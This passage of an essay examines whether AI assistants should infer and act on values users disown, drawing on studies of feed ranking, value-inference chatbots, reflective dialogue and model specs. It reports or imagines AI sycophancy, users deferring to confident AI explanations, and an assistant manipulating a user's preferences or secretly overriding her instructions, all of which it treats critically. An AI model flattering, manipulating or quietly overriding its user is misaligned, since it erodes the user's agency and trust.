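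The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the most recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much the recent tweets differed among themselves), and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24. Users rated the ranked tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated the political ones lower, by 0.18. In Twitter's own tests, people had spent more time on the site with the ranking switched on. So for politics at least, the ranking held people's attention better while giving them less of what they said they wanted.

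This doesn't contradict the lottery experiment, because the two studies use opposite standards. Ellis and Huang judged an agent by what people later did, whereas Milli and colleagues judged the ranking by what people said about each tweet. If Milli and colleagues had judged it by how long people spent on the site, Twitter's ranking would have done well. Neither study shows which standard is right.

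The users' answers weren't beyond criticism either. Milli and colleagues rearranged each user's tweets, about twenty in all, to put the ones that the user wanted first. The result was less angry and less hostile than Twitter's ranking. But most of the reduction in hostility came from dropping attacks on the user's own side, and attacks on the other side were about as common as before. A reader can say yes to an insult aimed at the other party without thinking that such insults do anyone any good. (With only twenty tweets to choose from, there may not have been many civil ones from the other side.)

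A more recent study suggests that it matters which behaviour one counts. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users about their values in autumn 2024, and used a language model to rate which values the posts in their feeds expressed. The values in posts from accounts that people followed correlated moderately with their stated values, at 0.30 on a scale from −1 to 1. The values that X's ranking promoted had a slight negative correlation with their stated values, at −0.15.

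People's reposts fitted their stated values best, at 0.41 for Democrats and 0.28 for Republicans, followed by likes, at 0.25 and 0.22. Replies hardly fitted at all, at −0.07 and 0.06, perhaps because people often reply to posts that annoy them. X's ranking gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so if people keep arguing with posts they hate, it may keep showing them more. This explanation is plausible, but Epstein and colleagues haven't tested it directly, and their data on personal engagement come from only 149 people.

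The lawyer's calendar also contains more than one kind of behaviour. She cancelled eleven dinners, but she must first have agreed to them, with time to think and nobody pressing her. Agreeing to a dinner is rather like following an account, while cancelling because a client has rung is more like replying to whatever has just appeared on the screen. An assistant that counts only how she spent each evening will miss the plans she made. Those plans may not show her real values, since people also make plans to feel like good friends. The assistant can't tell from the calendar alone whether her plans or her cancellations are better evidence of what she values.

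## How do people respond when an AI tells them what they value?

If an assistant can't tell from a calendar what the lawyer values, it could show her its best guess and ask whether it is right. Her answer would help only if we knew what she meant by "yes" or "no". In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) studied how people answer by trying out a procedure called the Value-Alignment Perception Toolkit on twenty people. The participants saw what an AI had inferred about their values and talked about whether it was right.

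### A portrait of someone's values from a month of chat

Participants spent several weeks texting a chatbot called Day, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, and sent it an average of 159 messages each. Its instructions were to chat like a good friend and didn't mention values, so people told it about their jobs, dinners and worries. They also filled in a standard questionnaire with 57 short descriptions of a person, such as "It is important to them to be wealthy", and scored each from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). The scores show how much weight someone gives to each of 19 values. A language model then answered the same questions for each participant, using only the chats.

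Each participant later compared two charts, one based on their own answers and one on the AI's, without knowing which was which. Fifteen thought their own chart represented them better, and five preferred the AI's. Yun and colleagues then revealed the labels and let participants read the AI's reasoning for every question.

The AI gave exactly the participant's score 30% of the time and came within one point 64% of the time. Two people picking scores at random would be within one point of each other 44% of the time. On questions about thinking for oneself, the AI came within one point 75% of the time, but its agreement with participants after correcting for chance was only 0.01, where 1 would be perfect. Presumably nearly everyone scored themselves highly, so the AI could get close by guessing high for all of them.

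Participants also rated answers that an AI had written in their name to questions about wealth, community and whatever they would ask a new friend, without knowing how it had produced each one. With the ratings converted to percentages, answers based on their chats scored 77% for likeness, and those based on randomly chosen values scored 51%. Answers meant to express the opposite of their views still scored 35%. So the chats contained something particular to each person, but people also found some likeness in answers based on random values.

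### What people disputed and what they took back

Participants often rejected a conclusion because of how the AI had reached it. A doctoral student gave himself 5 for the importance of being wealthy. The AI gave him 2, partly because he had mentioned having a cheap but good kebab for lunch, and he called that evidence "super forced". A business analyst gave herself 3 for avoiding shame. The AI gave her 6, with 95% confidence, because she had told Day that she existed as if she were embarrassed to exist. She answered that she didn't really care what other people thought of her. The AI had inferred from her embarrassment that she thought it important that nobody should shame her, but someone can be easily embarrassed without holding that value.

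Others took back their own answers. A marketer who had preferred the AI's chart found that she had misread some of the questions, including ones about leadership that the AI had read correctly. A Korean consultant attributed her cautious scores to a habit of picking the middle of the scale, which she thought was common among Koreans. Both had good reason to trust the AI's chart over their own because they had filled in the form badly, and neither had to discover a value she hadn't known about.

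A student of educational technology changed his mind with less reason. He had given himself 5 for wanting his country to be secure and stable, and the AI gave him 2 because the subject had never come up. When he read this, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." He had picked his own chart in the blind comparison, so the explanation probably changed his mind. It's a weak explanation, because people seldom chat to a friend about the stability of their country unless something threatens it. Yun and colleagues call this response automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement. The AI probably added to the bias by writing its explanations in the first person, which gave him a ready-made avowal in something like his own voice.

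The same student came closest to the lawyer's position. He had been talking himself into his choice of a PhD, and he thought that a wish to be rich "kind of leaks through in my chat". Perhaps, he said, the AI had picked up what he really believed as opposed to what he wanted. But the questionnaire couldn't show whether he thought being rich was worth wanting. Respondents had to describe who they were, not who they would like to be, so a 6 for wealth could come from someone proud of wanting money or someone ashamed of it.

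By the end, 13 of the 20 were convinced that AI can understand human values, and 7 agreed that it can have them. A person could form these opinions about AI in general after reading an impressive explanation that was wrong about him. Yun and colleagues say that participants' reactions don't verify the AI's conclusions. They recruited participants through their own contacts. The participants' average age was 23, and many were starting degrees or careers, so their values may have been less settled than the lawyer's.

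### What "yes, that is me" can mean

The lawyer's colleague, who read that he values teaching trainees more than winning cases, might have said "Yes, that is me" straight away. He might have recognised a value he already had. He might have deferred to the assistant because it had read two years of his records and sounded confident. Or he might have liked the idea and adopted it, making the value a new commitment that the assistant prompted.

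People can easily mistake deferring to an AI's description of them for recognizing themselves in it. They accept vague, general descriptions as specially true of themselves, which psychologists call the Barnum effect. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes this effect with AI. People found fictitious predictions about themselves more valid and more personal when the predictions were positive. *Divination by Prompt* (2026) examines Chinese social media users who ask the chatbot DeepSeek to tell their fortunes. Some of them call the results "scarily" accurate, though people are also more likely to post about a hit than a miss. Their sincere feeling that the chatbot has described them is not evidence that it has.

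If someone takes up a value because an AI attributed it to them, that new commitment is harder to criticise. *Knowing oneself with and through AI* (2025) argues that a chatbot's questions and interpretations can help shape the story a person tells about herself, as conversation with another person can. A teacher who tells a shy pupil that she is a born advocate may be wrong at the time but right ten years later. *Rewriting the Self* (2026), which looks at people using AI to recast their negative thoughts, reports that users see a new version as like themselves partly because it feels attainable. So when people say a description is like them, they may mean that they could become like that.

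People may not know which of these has happened to them. *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) quotes a user of an AI companion who had become more confident but couldn't say whether this came from "the raw affirmation that AI is so prone to give" or from working through some psychological problems.

The lawyer could also sigh and say "yes, that is me," but she would mean only that the summary fits her conduct. A patient in analysis may similarly accept an interpretation only intellectually.

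### Asking for reasons instead of agreement

One way to tell these apart is to ask the colleague what is so good about teaching trainees. If he talks about the trainee who froze at her first hearing and now runs trials alone, his reasons concern teaching itself. But if he says that he spent two hundred hours with trainees last year, or that the assistant has seen everything, he is giving evidence that he values teaching, and he could give the same kind of evidence about a stranger.

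| What his "yes" is | Asked why teaching matters | If the summary turns out to describe someone else | Signs the assistant never saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recognition** | He talks about trainees and what becomes of them. | He still thinks teaching matters more. | He remembers several from years ago. |
| **Deference** | He cites his calendar or the assistant. | He drops the idea. | He can't think of many. |
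| **New commitment** | He talks about trainees and what becomes of them. | He still thinks teaching matters more. | He finds few in the past, but his next year looks different. |

His reasons can help separate deference from recognition and new commitment, but they can't distinguish the last two, because someone who adopted a value this morning may explain it as well as someone who has held it for years. That requires looking at his past. If he once turned down a famous case because a trainee needed him, and the assistant had no record of it, he probably already held the value.

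The sign can also mislead. Lear's Mr. A always had reasons for feeling betrayed, and a quick-witted lawyer could probably defend any ranking for ten minutes. The colleague may just repeat the assistant's reasons, so it's better to ask about a case the assistant didn't mention, such as whether he would give up a promotion to keep his trainees. Conversely, some people are devoted to their gardens but can say only that they like being out there. That is still a remark about the garden, and it seems enough.

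By this standard, the student who gave up his concern for national stability looks deferential. He cited a fact about himself, that he didn't think about it, and didn't address whether it would matter if his country fell apart.

Researchers have mostly asked whether people think an AI understands what matters to them and acts accordingly, rather than how people respond when it tells them what they value. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) measures these two perceptions separately with a questionnaire. It notes that users' behavior alone can't show why they accept an output or whether it reflects what matters to them. The questionnaire is useful for studying trust, but a user who had been talked into a value could give the AI the highest scores on both measures.

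### Does dialogue reveal a value or help to make one?

An AI could also ask people for their reasons before drawing conclusions about them. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes a system that does this. In the first experiment, 21 people from the University of Waterloo watched an agent collect apples on a grid where it and three other agents each owned an orchard, and judged whether it behaved respectfully. After they had commented on a few examples, GPT-3.5 guessed which features they were relying on, suggested others they might consider, and asked why these did or didn't matter to them. The system then used each person's whole conversation to predict their judgements of new examples.

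Participants meant very different things by respect. Together they used 12 features, such as whether the agent stayed in its own orchard or picked up rubbish before apples, and only two participants used the same set.

Blair and colleagues compared the system with a version that left out the reflective dialogue. The full system was right 68% of the time and the simpler one 59%, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. In a second experiment, nine people judged what a self-driving car should do when someone would be hurt either way. The full system scored 65% and the simpler one 53%, but with so few people, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 27 points.

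An ordinary machine-learning model trained on 30 labelled examples from each person scored 59% on the apples but 79% on the car. Dialogue therefore seems most useful when people disagree a lot and have labelled few examples. It may also help people put their preferences into words, which Ellis and Huang's participants found difficult to do for lotteries.

The full system could have predicted better because the dialogue uncovered what people already thought or because it changed their views. Several participants said that the system's suggestions had changed what they meant by respect, and a third of those in the apple experiment went through the examples again after the dialogue. All the participants labelled the test examples straight afterwards. If a suggestion had just changed someone's view, the full system had a record of the change that the simpler one lacked, which would improve its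 predictions. Changed views can't be the whole explanation, since only one of the nine people in the car experiment went back to the examples, and the dialogue still helped.

Participants did at least give reasons about the agent and the orchards, so those who changed their minds may have done so by thinking about respect. I would count that as a good outcome if it lasted. But people can fairly easily revise their views of coloured squares picking apples, and it would be worrying if someone changed her mind about her marriage in fifteen minutes.

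### Verdicts on request, and assistants that agree

Outside the laboratory, people often ask an AI to judge for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Among other things, they looked for users handing their moral judgements over to the AI, since its values could then override theirs. They examined 7,883 conversations where this risk was moderate or severe. Fewer than one in a thousand of all conversations were severe cases.

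In these conversations, users nearly always asked for a verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong", and rarely pushed back. The AI told them that a partner was toxic, or that they deserved better, without helping them work out what they wanted from a relationship. People ask their friends such questions too, and a transcript can't show whether someone thought the matter over afterwards. Sharma and colleagues found no case in which a user's value judgement had demonstrably become distorted. But their method could detect a case only if the user recognised the harm and said so in the same conversation, which someone who had fully adopted another's view would have no reason to do.

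Some users sent messages that the AI had drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Yet in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. A user's approval at the time is therefore poor evidence that the AI has helped her express her own values.

The influence can be less direct. *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that people's views of themselves can move towards the personality of the chatbot they talk to. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026), which discusses this work, adds that users remain largely unaware of the shift. If the colleague has spent a year talking to a warm and patient assistant, he may find it easier to see himself as a born teacher, and his "yes" would feel just like recognising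 something true about himself.

An assistant can also go wrong by giving in to the user. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested 14 models on messages that invite agreement, including users' doubtful claims about themselves. They counted agreement as a fault only where the model should have corrected or questioned the user. Putting a profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of such agreement by about 7 percentage points. The users were synthetic and each model gave a single reply, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to a real person over months. Still, if the lawyer objects to her summary and the assistant immediately assures her that her friends come first, she should be a little suspicious.

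### Would they still say yes a year later?

Yun and colleagues discussed each participant's portrait in a single interview, and Blair and colleagues tested their system minutes after the dialogue. Neither study shows whether people later stood by what they had said. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (Yun, Taranova and colleagues, 2026) reports that some participants revised their view of themselves on the spot, and calls for a study of at least a year to find out whether such views settle or drift into an echo chamber.

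A follow-up study would need to do more than show people the same portrait a year later and ask whether it was still like them, because someone who had deferred to the AI might have repeated its description to friends so often that it now felt obvious. During that year, the study should also ask the colleague what he thinks of teaching, without reminding him of the summary, and check whether he kept his afternoons with the trainees when a big case came in. It should ask the lawyer how much her friends matter to her and check whether she still cancels dinners with them, since she might give the same answer as before despite having cancelled another six.

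## Should an AI assistant act on a value its user cannot endorse?

On a Thursday afternoon, the lawyer is in court with her phone switched off. She has told the assistant to accept or decline requests for her time. At three o'clock, a senior partner asks her to spend the weekend on a new client's case and wants an answer by five. An old friend has already bought a train ticket to come and stay with her on Saturday.

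The lawyer has accepted nine of her last ten weekend assignments, so the assistant has good reason to think she would accept this one. But she has also told it that her friends are worth more than her standing. If the assistant accepts for her, it will be acting on a value that she has but rejects.

### Predicting, asking and acting

The assistant could use the value only to predict her answer. If it expects her to accept, it might collect the client's papers so that she can start early. For this purpose, the ranking of standing above friends has to be hers only in the sense that it is part of her psychology. The prediction is right if she would accept, even if she would dislike herself for it. Predictions aren't always harmless, though. If the assistant tells the partner that she'll probably say yes, he will put her name down, and she will be committed even though nobody has accepted.

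The assistant could also raise the value with her as a hypothesis. When she comes out of court, it might mention that she nearly always takes weekend work, remind her of what she said about her friends, and ask what she wants to do. This makes sense only if she can answer for the ranking and reconsider it, as she can't with a fact like her shoe size. She doesn't have to approve of the ranking, and she can say that the assistant is wrong about her.

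Accepting in her name requires more, because the partner will treat the acceptance as her word. In her own work, she may be certain that a client who has settled six similar claims will settle the seventh, but she still needs his instructions before she settles it for him. Likewise, the assistant can't treat her ranking as authority to accept unless the ranking reflects her own view, and she has said that it doesn't.

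People can authorise things they don't endorse. If the lawyer texts "Accept it, I know I'll regret it", the assistant should accept, because it's her weekend. What she endorses matters when her instructions leave the decision open, as they do on Thursday. "Accept or decline for me" could mean giving the answer she would probably give or the one she would think right, and most people never have to specify which.

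### Following what she does

On a revealed-preference view, the assistant should accept. The best argument for this is that people are bad at saying what they want. In Ellis and Huang's example, a traveller asks an AI agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent buys a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover, which the traveller would have ruled out if he had thought of it. The agent might have learned this from his past bookings, just as past choices were a slightly better guide than written instructions in the lottery experiment.

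The view is also fairly modest. The lawyer keeps praising friendship but choosing clients, and it isn't obvious that her assistant should act on what she praises rather than what she chooses. If it declines a work invitation for her, she may have to ring the partner at six to say that she can come after all. A human secretary who overruled an employer's habits because of something the employer once said about friendship might be dismissed.

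Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, accept part of this. When people buy groceries or plan a trip, they usually know how to trade quality against cost, or time against comfort, so software can reasonably learn a single score for each option. But they deny that a score learned in one setting shows what a person wants in general, or that every choice has such a score. Someone may find two options so different that neither is better, yet they aren't equal. An assistant can therefore use the lawyer's past aisle seats to decide what to book next time, but it may not be able to work out from her past weekends what to do with the next one.

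A further problem is that the assistant's own actions become part of the record it acts on. The lawyer has accepted nine of ten assignments. If the assistant accepts the next ten for her, her acceptance rate rises from 90% to 95%, and the assistant looks better justified than before, although she made none of the last ten choices.

Leaving the assistant's own decisions out of the evidence of what she values would solve only part of the problem. After ten more weekends of work, partners will ask her first and friends will have stopped suggesting visits, so her later choices will lean towards work even when she makes them herself. Edelman and colleagues discuss value collapse, in which people drift from the many things they cared about towards thin goals that are easy to optimise. An assistant could cause this even if it predicted her choices perfectly at every step.

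So her behaviour is a good basis for predicting her and choosing her seats, but not for committing her to something when she has already said what she thinks of the pattern. A defender of revealed preference can count that statement as one more piece of behaviour, but the nineteen weekends would then outweigh it.

### Judging by what she will endorse later

Another view holds that an assistant should act on a value only if the person would endorse it on reflection. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) develop a version of this view that looks at how a person changes over time. They think AI systems can't avoid influencing what people want, and ask which influences are acceptable.

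One account divides preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, long-term commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. A lawyer might want to please a partner at her firm this afternoon, aim for promotion, think of herself as someone who never lets a client down, and value friendship. Each layer can change, and the layers can conflict with one another.

In their model, θ_t stands for a person's preferences at time t. The path τ contains everything that happens up to a final time T, including her circumstances, her beliefs, what the AI does and how it presents her options. Their measure of reflective endorsement is

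D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε.

D is her dissatisfaction with the path when she judges it by her final preferences, θ_T. It is high if she thinks a readily available change would have made the path better, and low if she stands by what happened. The number ε is the most dissatisfaction the system may cause.

Acting on a value the user cannot endorse has an obvious appeal, because people often regret what they wanted at the time and are later glad of things they hated, such as months of physiotherapy. An assistant that considered only its user's current wishes would get both kinds of case wrong.

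Kanwal and Tran leave open how to calculate D. In a simple version, the lawyer rates the year she had and the alternative out of ten, and D is the amount by which the alternative wins, or zero if it doesn't. Here are some invented ratings:

| When she gives the ratings | A year of accepting weekend work | A year of mostly declining it | Dissatisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 4 | 7 | 3 if she accepts, 0 if she declines |
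| After a year of accepting | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| After a year of declining | 4 | 8 | 0 |

She would end up approving of whichever year she had, so both pass the test of later approval, even though today she would reject the year of accepting assignments. If the assistant spent that year accepting them in her name, praising her stamina and letting friends' messages sink down her inbox, it helped to bring about her approval. A cult can influence its recruits in a similar way, and they may also rate their first year an eight.

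Kanwal and Tran object to ordinary preference satisfaction because it can't distinguish systems that respect people from systems that "achieve compliance by shaping what humans come to want". Their endorsement measure has the same weakness when used alone, which is presumably why they combine it with other constraints.

One of these, bounded influence, compares a person's expected preferences with what they would have been under some baseline, such as having no assistant. The gap at each moment must stay below a fixed limit, and the gaps added up over time must stay below an influence budget. Suppose that without the assistant, the lawyer would give standing a weight of 60 out of 100 each week. With it, the weight rises to 61, then 62, and so on. After nine weeks the gaps add up to 45, and after ten they add up to 55, so a budget of 50 would stop the assistant in the tenth week. (Kanwal and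 Tran describe the limit on each gap as a limit on speed. As written, it caps the size of the gap, so a sudden jump to just under the cap would be allowed.)

This would restrain an assistant that hid her friends' messages. But the result depends on the baseline. Without an assistant, the firm would go on shaping what she wants, so the measure would treat the firm's influence as neutral. An assistant would use up its budget by helping her see her friends again, but would use none by leaving her to the firm. Kanwal and Tran concede that a no-intervention baseline isn't enough where a person's path already reflects harms such as discrimination or addiction. They say someone has to decide which changes count as improvements, so her final endorsement can't settle which ones do.

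Their constraint of inner coherence has a similar gap. It limits the conflict between layers of preference, as when a person works to support their family but the work keeps them away from their family. They suggest revising the practical goal so that it serves the deeper commitment again. That is sensible, but the formula measures only how much the layers disagree, so the lawyer's layers would also agree if she stopped caring about her friends.

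Requiring her to endorse the year both now and at the end would rule out the assistant that wears down her friendships, but it would rule out too much else, since many people love a life at forty that they would have rejected at twenty. It would be better to tell her how the assistant had influenced her and then ask again. If she learned that it had buried her friends' messages, she might no longer give the year an eight. She might also have changed so much that she wouldn't care, so the test could still fail, but this addition would make it harder for a cult to pass.

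At three o'clock on Thursday, the assistant can only predict the lawyer's future preferences, largely from her behaviour, which raises the same difficulties as before. The best available evidence of what she would endorse is what she said when she last thought about it, and that favours declining. Kanwal and Tran add that when a system is unsure of someone's preferences, it should keep that person's options open. So the assistant should first ask the partner whether he can wait until the lawyer is out of court.

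### Asking what the weekend is for

Edelman and colleagues want AI systems to use "thick models of value", which represent why people choose as they do as well as what they choose. In one version, a person's values are the things they pay attention to in a meaningful choice, excluding anything that is only a means to something else. If someone says they want to live healthily, an assistant would find out whether they care about enjoying physical activity or about living as long as possible, instead of just helping them improve their blood test results.

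In Moral Graph Elicitation, a method by Klingefjord and colleagues, a language model interviews people about difficult cases. One case was how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who was considering an abortion. Some participants wanted it to tell her not to have one, because of the Bible. When they reflected on what they would consider in choosing a response, they mentioned whether the girl could talk to trusted people with more life experience, and whether she could connect the choice to her own faith and conscience. People who disagree about abortion might agree that these things matter. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% thought that both the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

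This method could change the question for the lawyer. She likes professional standing partly as a means to interesting cases and to making judges listen, so the assistant would look at what the partner is offering. If the weekend's work is checking documents to impress a client, she would defend little in its favour. If the case raises a legal question she has waited years to argue, she could defend either accepting or declining, and the assistant has a reason to get a message to her in court. The assistant couldn't tell these weekends apart from her record alone, because she has accepted both kinds.

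The method may leave out the fact that the lawyer also enjoys being admired, whether or not any interesting work follows. Edelman and colleagues say that they constrain the form of values without deciding which ones people should hold. But one approach they discuss requires a value to be part of living well, so someone must judge whether being admired qualifies. An assistant that left it out would describe her more flatteringly but predict her behavior less accurately.

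The interviewer may also supply the values that it reports. Edelman and colleagues warn that in long conversations with a model, it becomes hard to separate what users want from what they accepted because the model suggested it. They are criticizing systems that store values as ordinary text, but the criticism seems to apply to interviews conducted by a language model too. They also describe their own approach as still mostly theoretical, and Kanwal and Tran object that it lacks mechanisms for training or controlling a system. Still, the lawyer can dispute a reason the assistant has written down more easily than she can dispute a weight of 61.

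Zhi-Xuan and colleagues put less emphasis on describing her values correctly. They argue that an assistant should live up to a shared ideal of a good assistant rather than try to satisfy its user's preferences. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows exactly what she values, and doesn't carry a preference from one setting to another without good reason. It accepts that some choices are hard, and helps her make them without pretending to know which option is best. It lets her values change but doesn't manipulate them. It also respects other people, including a friend with a train ticket.

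This ideal fits the case well, except that the lawyer asked the assistant to choose. She delegated because she was busy, and she won't want an assistant that returns every difficult message with a list of considerations. Respecting her autonomy includes letting her hand some choices over. The ideal might allow the assistant to settle small matters and hold larger ones for her, but somebody has to decide which matters count as small. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think society should work out such standards collectively, but until it does, the companies that make assistants will mostly set them.

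### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. Claude should attend to what users ask for, the goals behind the request, and standards they might not think to mention. It should also respect their right to make decisions about their own lives, and care about their long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic.

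In the programming examples of unstated interests, a user who asks Claude to fix one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices. The user probably also wants Claude to keep to the same programming language. The user would agree to both at once if asked, whereas the lawyer has considered her supposed value and rejected it. So these examples support acting on interests that users would recognise, but don't obviously extend to values they disown.

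The document also tells Claude not to assume too much about what a user "really" wants, and to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. Both favour consulting the lawyer. The document comes closest to a test of endorsement when it says that relying on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who wants a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it. Similarly, the lawyer may be happy to let software answer her messages but not want it to decide how much her friends matter.

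OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the company's rules on 29 October 2026. OpenAI wants its models to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to what people intend. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new section called "consider context carefully" explains how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's view of what someone wants. One of the Spec's five core values is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

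The lawyer's case is difficult. Her context contains both her weekends and what she said about them, so considering it carefully doesn't by itself produce an answer. The emphasis on agency favours asking her. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complains that in many of its new examples, several considerations already support the answer, so the examples don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

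Both documents also describe the companies' aims, which their models may not meet. Askell and colleagues say so in their preface, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

### If the partner won't wait

If the assistant can't reach the lawyer and the partner insists on an answer by five, I think it should decline, tell him she has a guest, and let her know as soon as she turns on her phone.

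It is not clear whether wrongly declining or wrongly accepting is the worse mistake. If the assistant wrongly declines, the user can ring the partner at six, but he may have given the case to someone else by then. She has to let down either the partner or her friend if it wrongly accepts.

The better reason is that she has not authorised the assistant to act on her habit. If she had never said anything about her friends and her work, the assistant could fairly have treated the habit as tacit permission, just as it books aisle seats without asking. But a habit counts as permission only if the person hasn't objected to it, and she has. Her statement about her friends doesn't mention this weekend and may be partly wishful, but it is the only guidance the assistant has that she was prepared to endorse.

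She can change this whenever she likes. If she finds on Thursday evening that she is furious about losing the case, she can tell the assistant to always accept work from that partner. It should do so, even if she still says that friends matter more.

### When the inferred value is the better one

Declining is easy to accept partly because most people think well of friendship. Another case is a father who cut off his son for leaving the family's religion. He says the boy is nothing to him, but he has paid his son's phone bill every month for three years and reads everything the son posts. When an invitation to the son's wedding arrives, the father tells his assistant to decline it.

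The assistant has good evidence that the user loves his son, and most people would think better of that love than of the principle he professes. A defender of reflective endorsement could add that if the user had gone, he might be deeply grateful in ten years.

Even so, the assistant shouldn't accept for him. If a friend sells your car without asking and gets an excellent price, you may be delighted, but she didn't have your permission when she sold it. Before sending the reply, the assistant could mention the phone bill, ask whether he is sure, and offer to wait until the deadline. If he repeats the instruction, it should decline the invitation.

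A good human secretary might quietly delay posting the letter for a week, and the father might thank her for it later. Perhaps she would be right, but she would have known him for years and would have to face him if she was wrong. An assistant with millions of users would be applying a policy of quietly disobeying people whenever it judged their hidden values better than their stated ones. Experiments on true selves found that people tend to find the true self in whatever they themselves approve of, and the people who train an assistant probably do so too. The policy would therefore tend to replace users' stated values with the trainers' own.

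Some instructions are bad enough that an assistant should refuse them, but the reason has little to do with the user's hidden values. If Huckleberry Finn had asked an assistant to help return Jim to slavery, the assistant should have refused because of what would happen to Jim, and it should equally have refused a boy who felt no sympathy for him. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that a good assistant might try to dissuade someone who wishes harm out of anger, and might refuse to harm others directly. The father's absence from the wedding will hurt his son, but the father still gets to decide whether to go.

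### When nobody can ask

An assistant can ask the lawyer or the father in a short message, but Ruth, a retired bus driver who is unconscious after a stroke, can't answer. Her doctors want to know whether she would accept a ventilator, and she left no instructions. In such cases a relative usually has to judge what the patient would have chosen, which is hard. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006) reviewed studies that compared the guesses of relatives and other surrogates with patients' own answers, and found that the guesses were right 68% of the time.

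Some bioethicists proposed software that would predict a patient's preference from those of people with similar characteristics, such as age and sex. Critics objected that even an accurate prediction would ignore the patient's own reasons. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Brian Earp and colleagues therefore propose further training a language model on material specific to the patient, such as her earlier treatment decisions. They argue that its predictions could be more accurate for her and would reflect her reasons and values more directly.

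This is an improvement, but a personal record can still mix values Ruth would have defended with patterns she would have disowned. Suppose she once wrote to her sister Joan that she would never want to live as their mother did, on machines and knowing nobody, but over the next ten years accepted every treatment a doctor offered her, usually because she was frightened. A model trained on her whole record might predict that she would accept the ventilator. The prediction could even be right, in that she would say yes out of fear if she woke for a minute and someone asked her. But her letter is evidence of a view she had thought about and given reasons for. A useful predictor would show Joan the letter as well as the percentage.

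Jakob Mainz raises an objection based on autonomy in *The patient preference predictor and the objection from higher-order preferences* (2023). Patients may have preferences about how others decide for them, as well as about the treatment. If Ruth would have hated having software work out what she wanted, using it disregards one of her wishes even if its prediction about the ventilator is correct. Mainz was writing about predictors based on other people's preferences, but his objection applies at least as strongly to one that reads her letters.

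Asking the software to predict whether Ruth would have minded would mean using it on her before anyone knew whether she objected. It is better to ask people while they can still answer. Ruth could have said that she wanted Joan to see a prediction and be free to ignore it, or that she didn't want this. She would then have endorsed the procedure, though not its result.

She didn't, and most doctors will meet many patients like her. The objection also applies to relatives, since some people would hate to have their brother decide for them, and hospitals still have to turn to someone. So I don't think Ruth's silence rules out using the software. Joan can treat the prediction as evidence, much as she would treat the memories of Ruth's friends. But the authority to decide comes from the law, or from Ruth if Ruth had appointed her, and even perfectly accurate software would not give Joan more of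 it.
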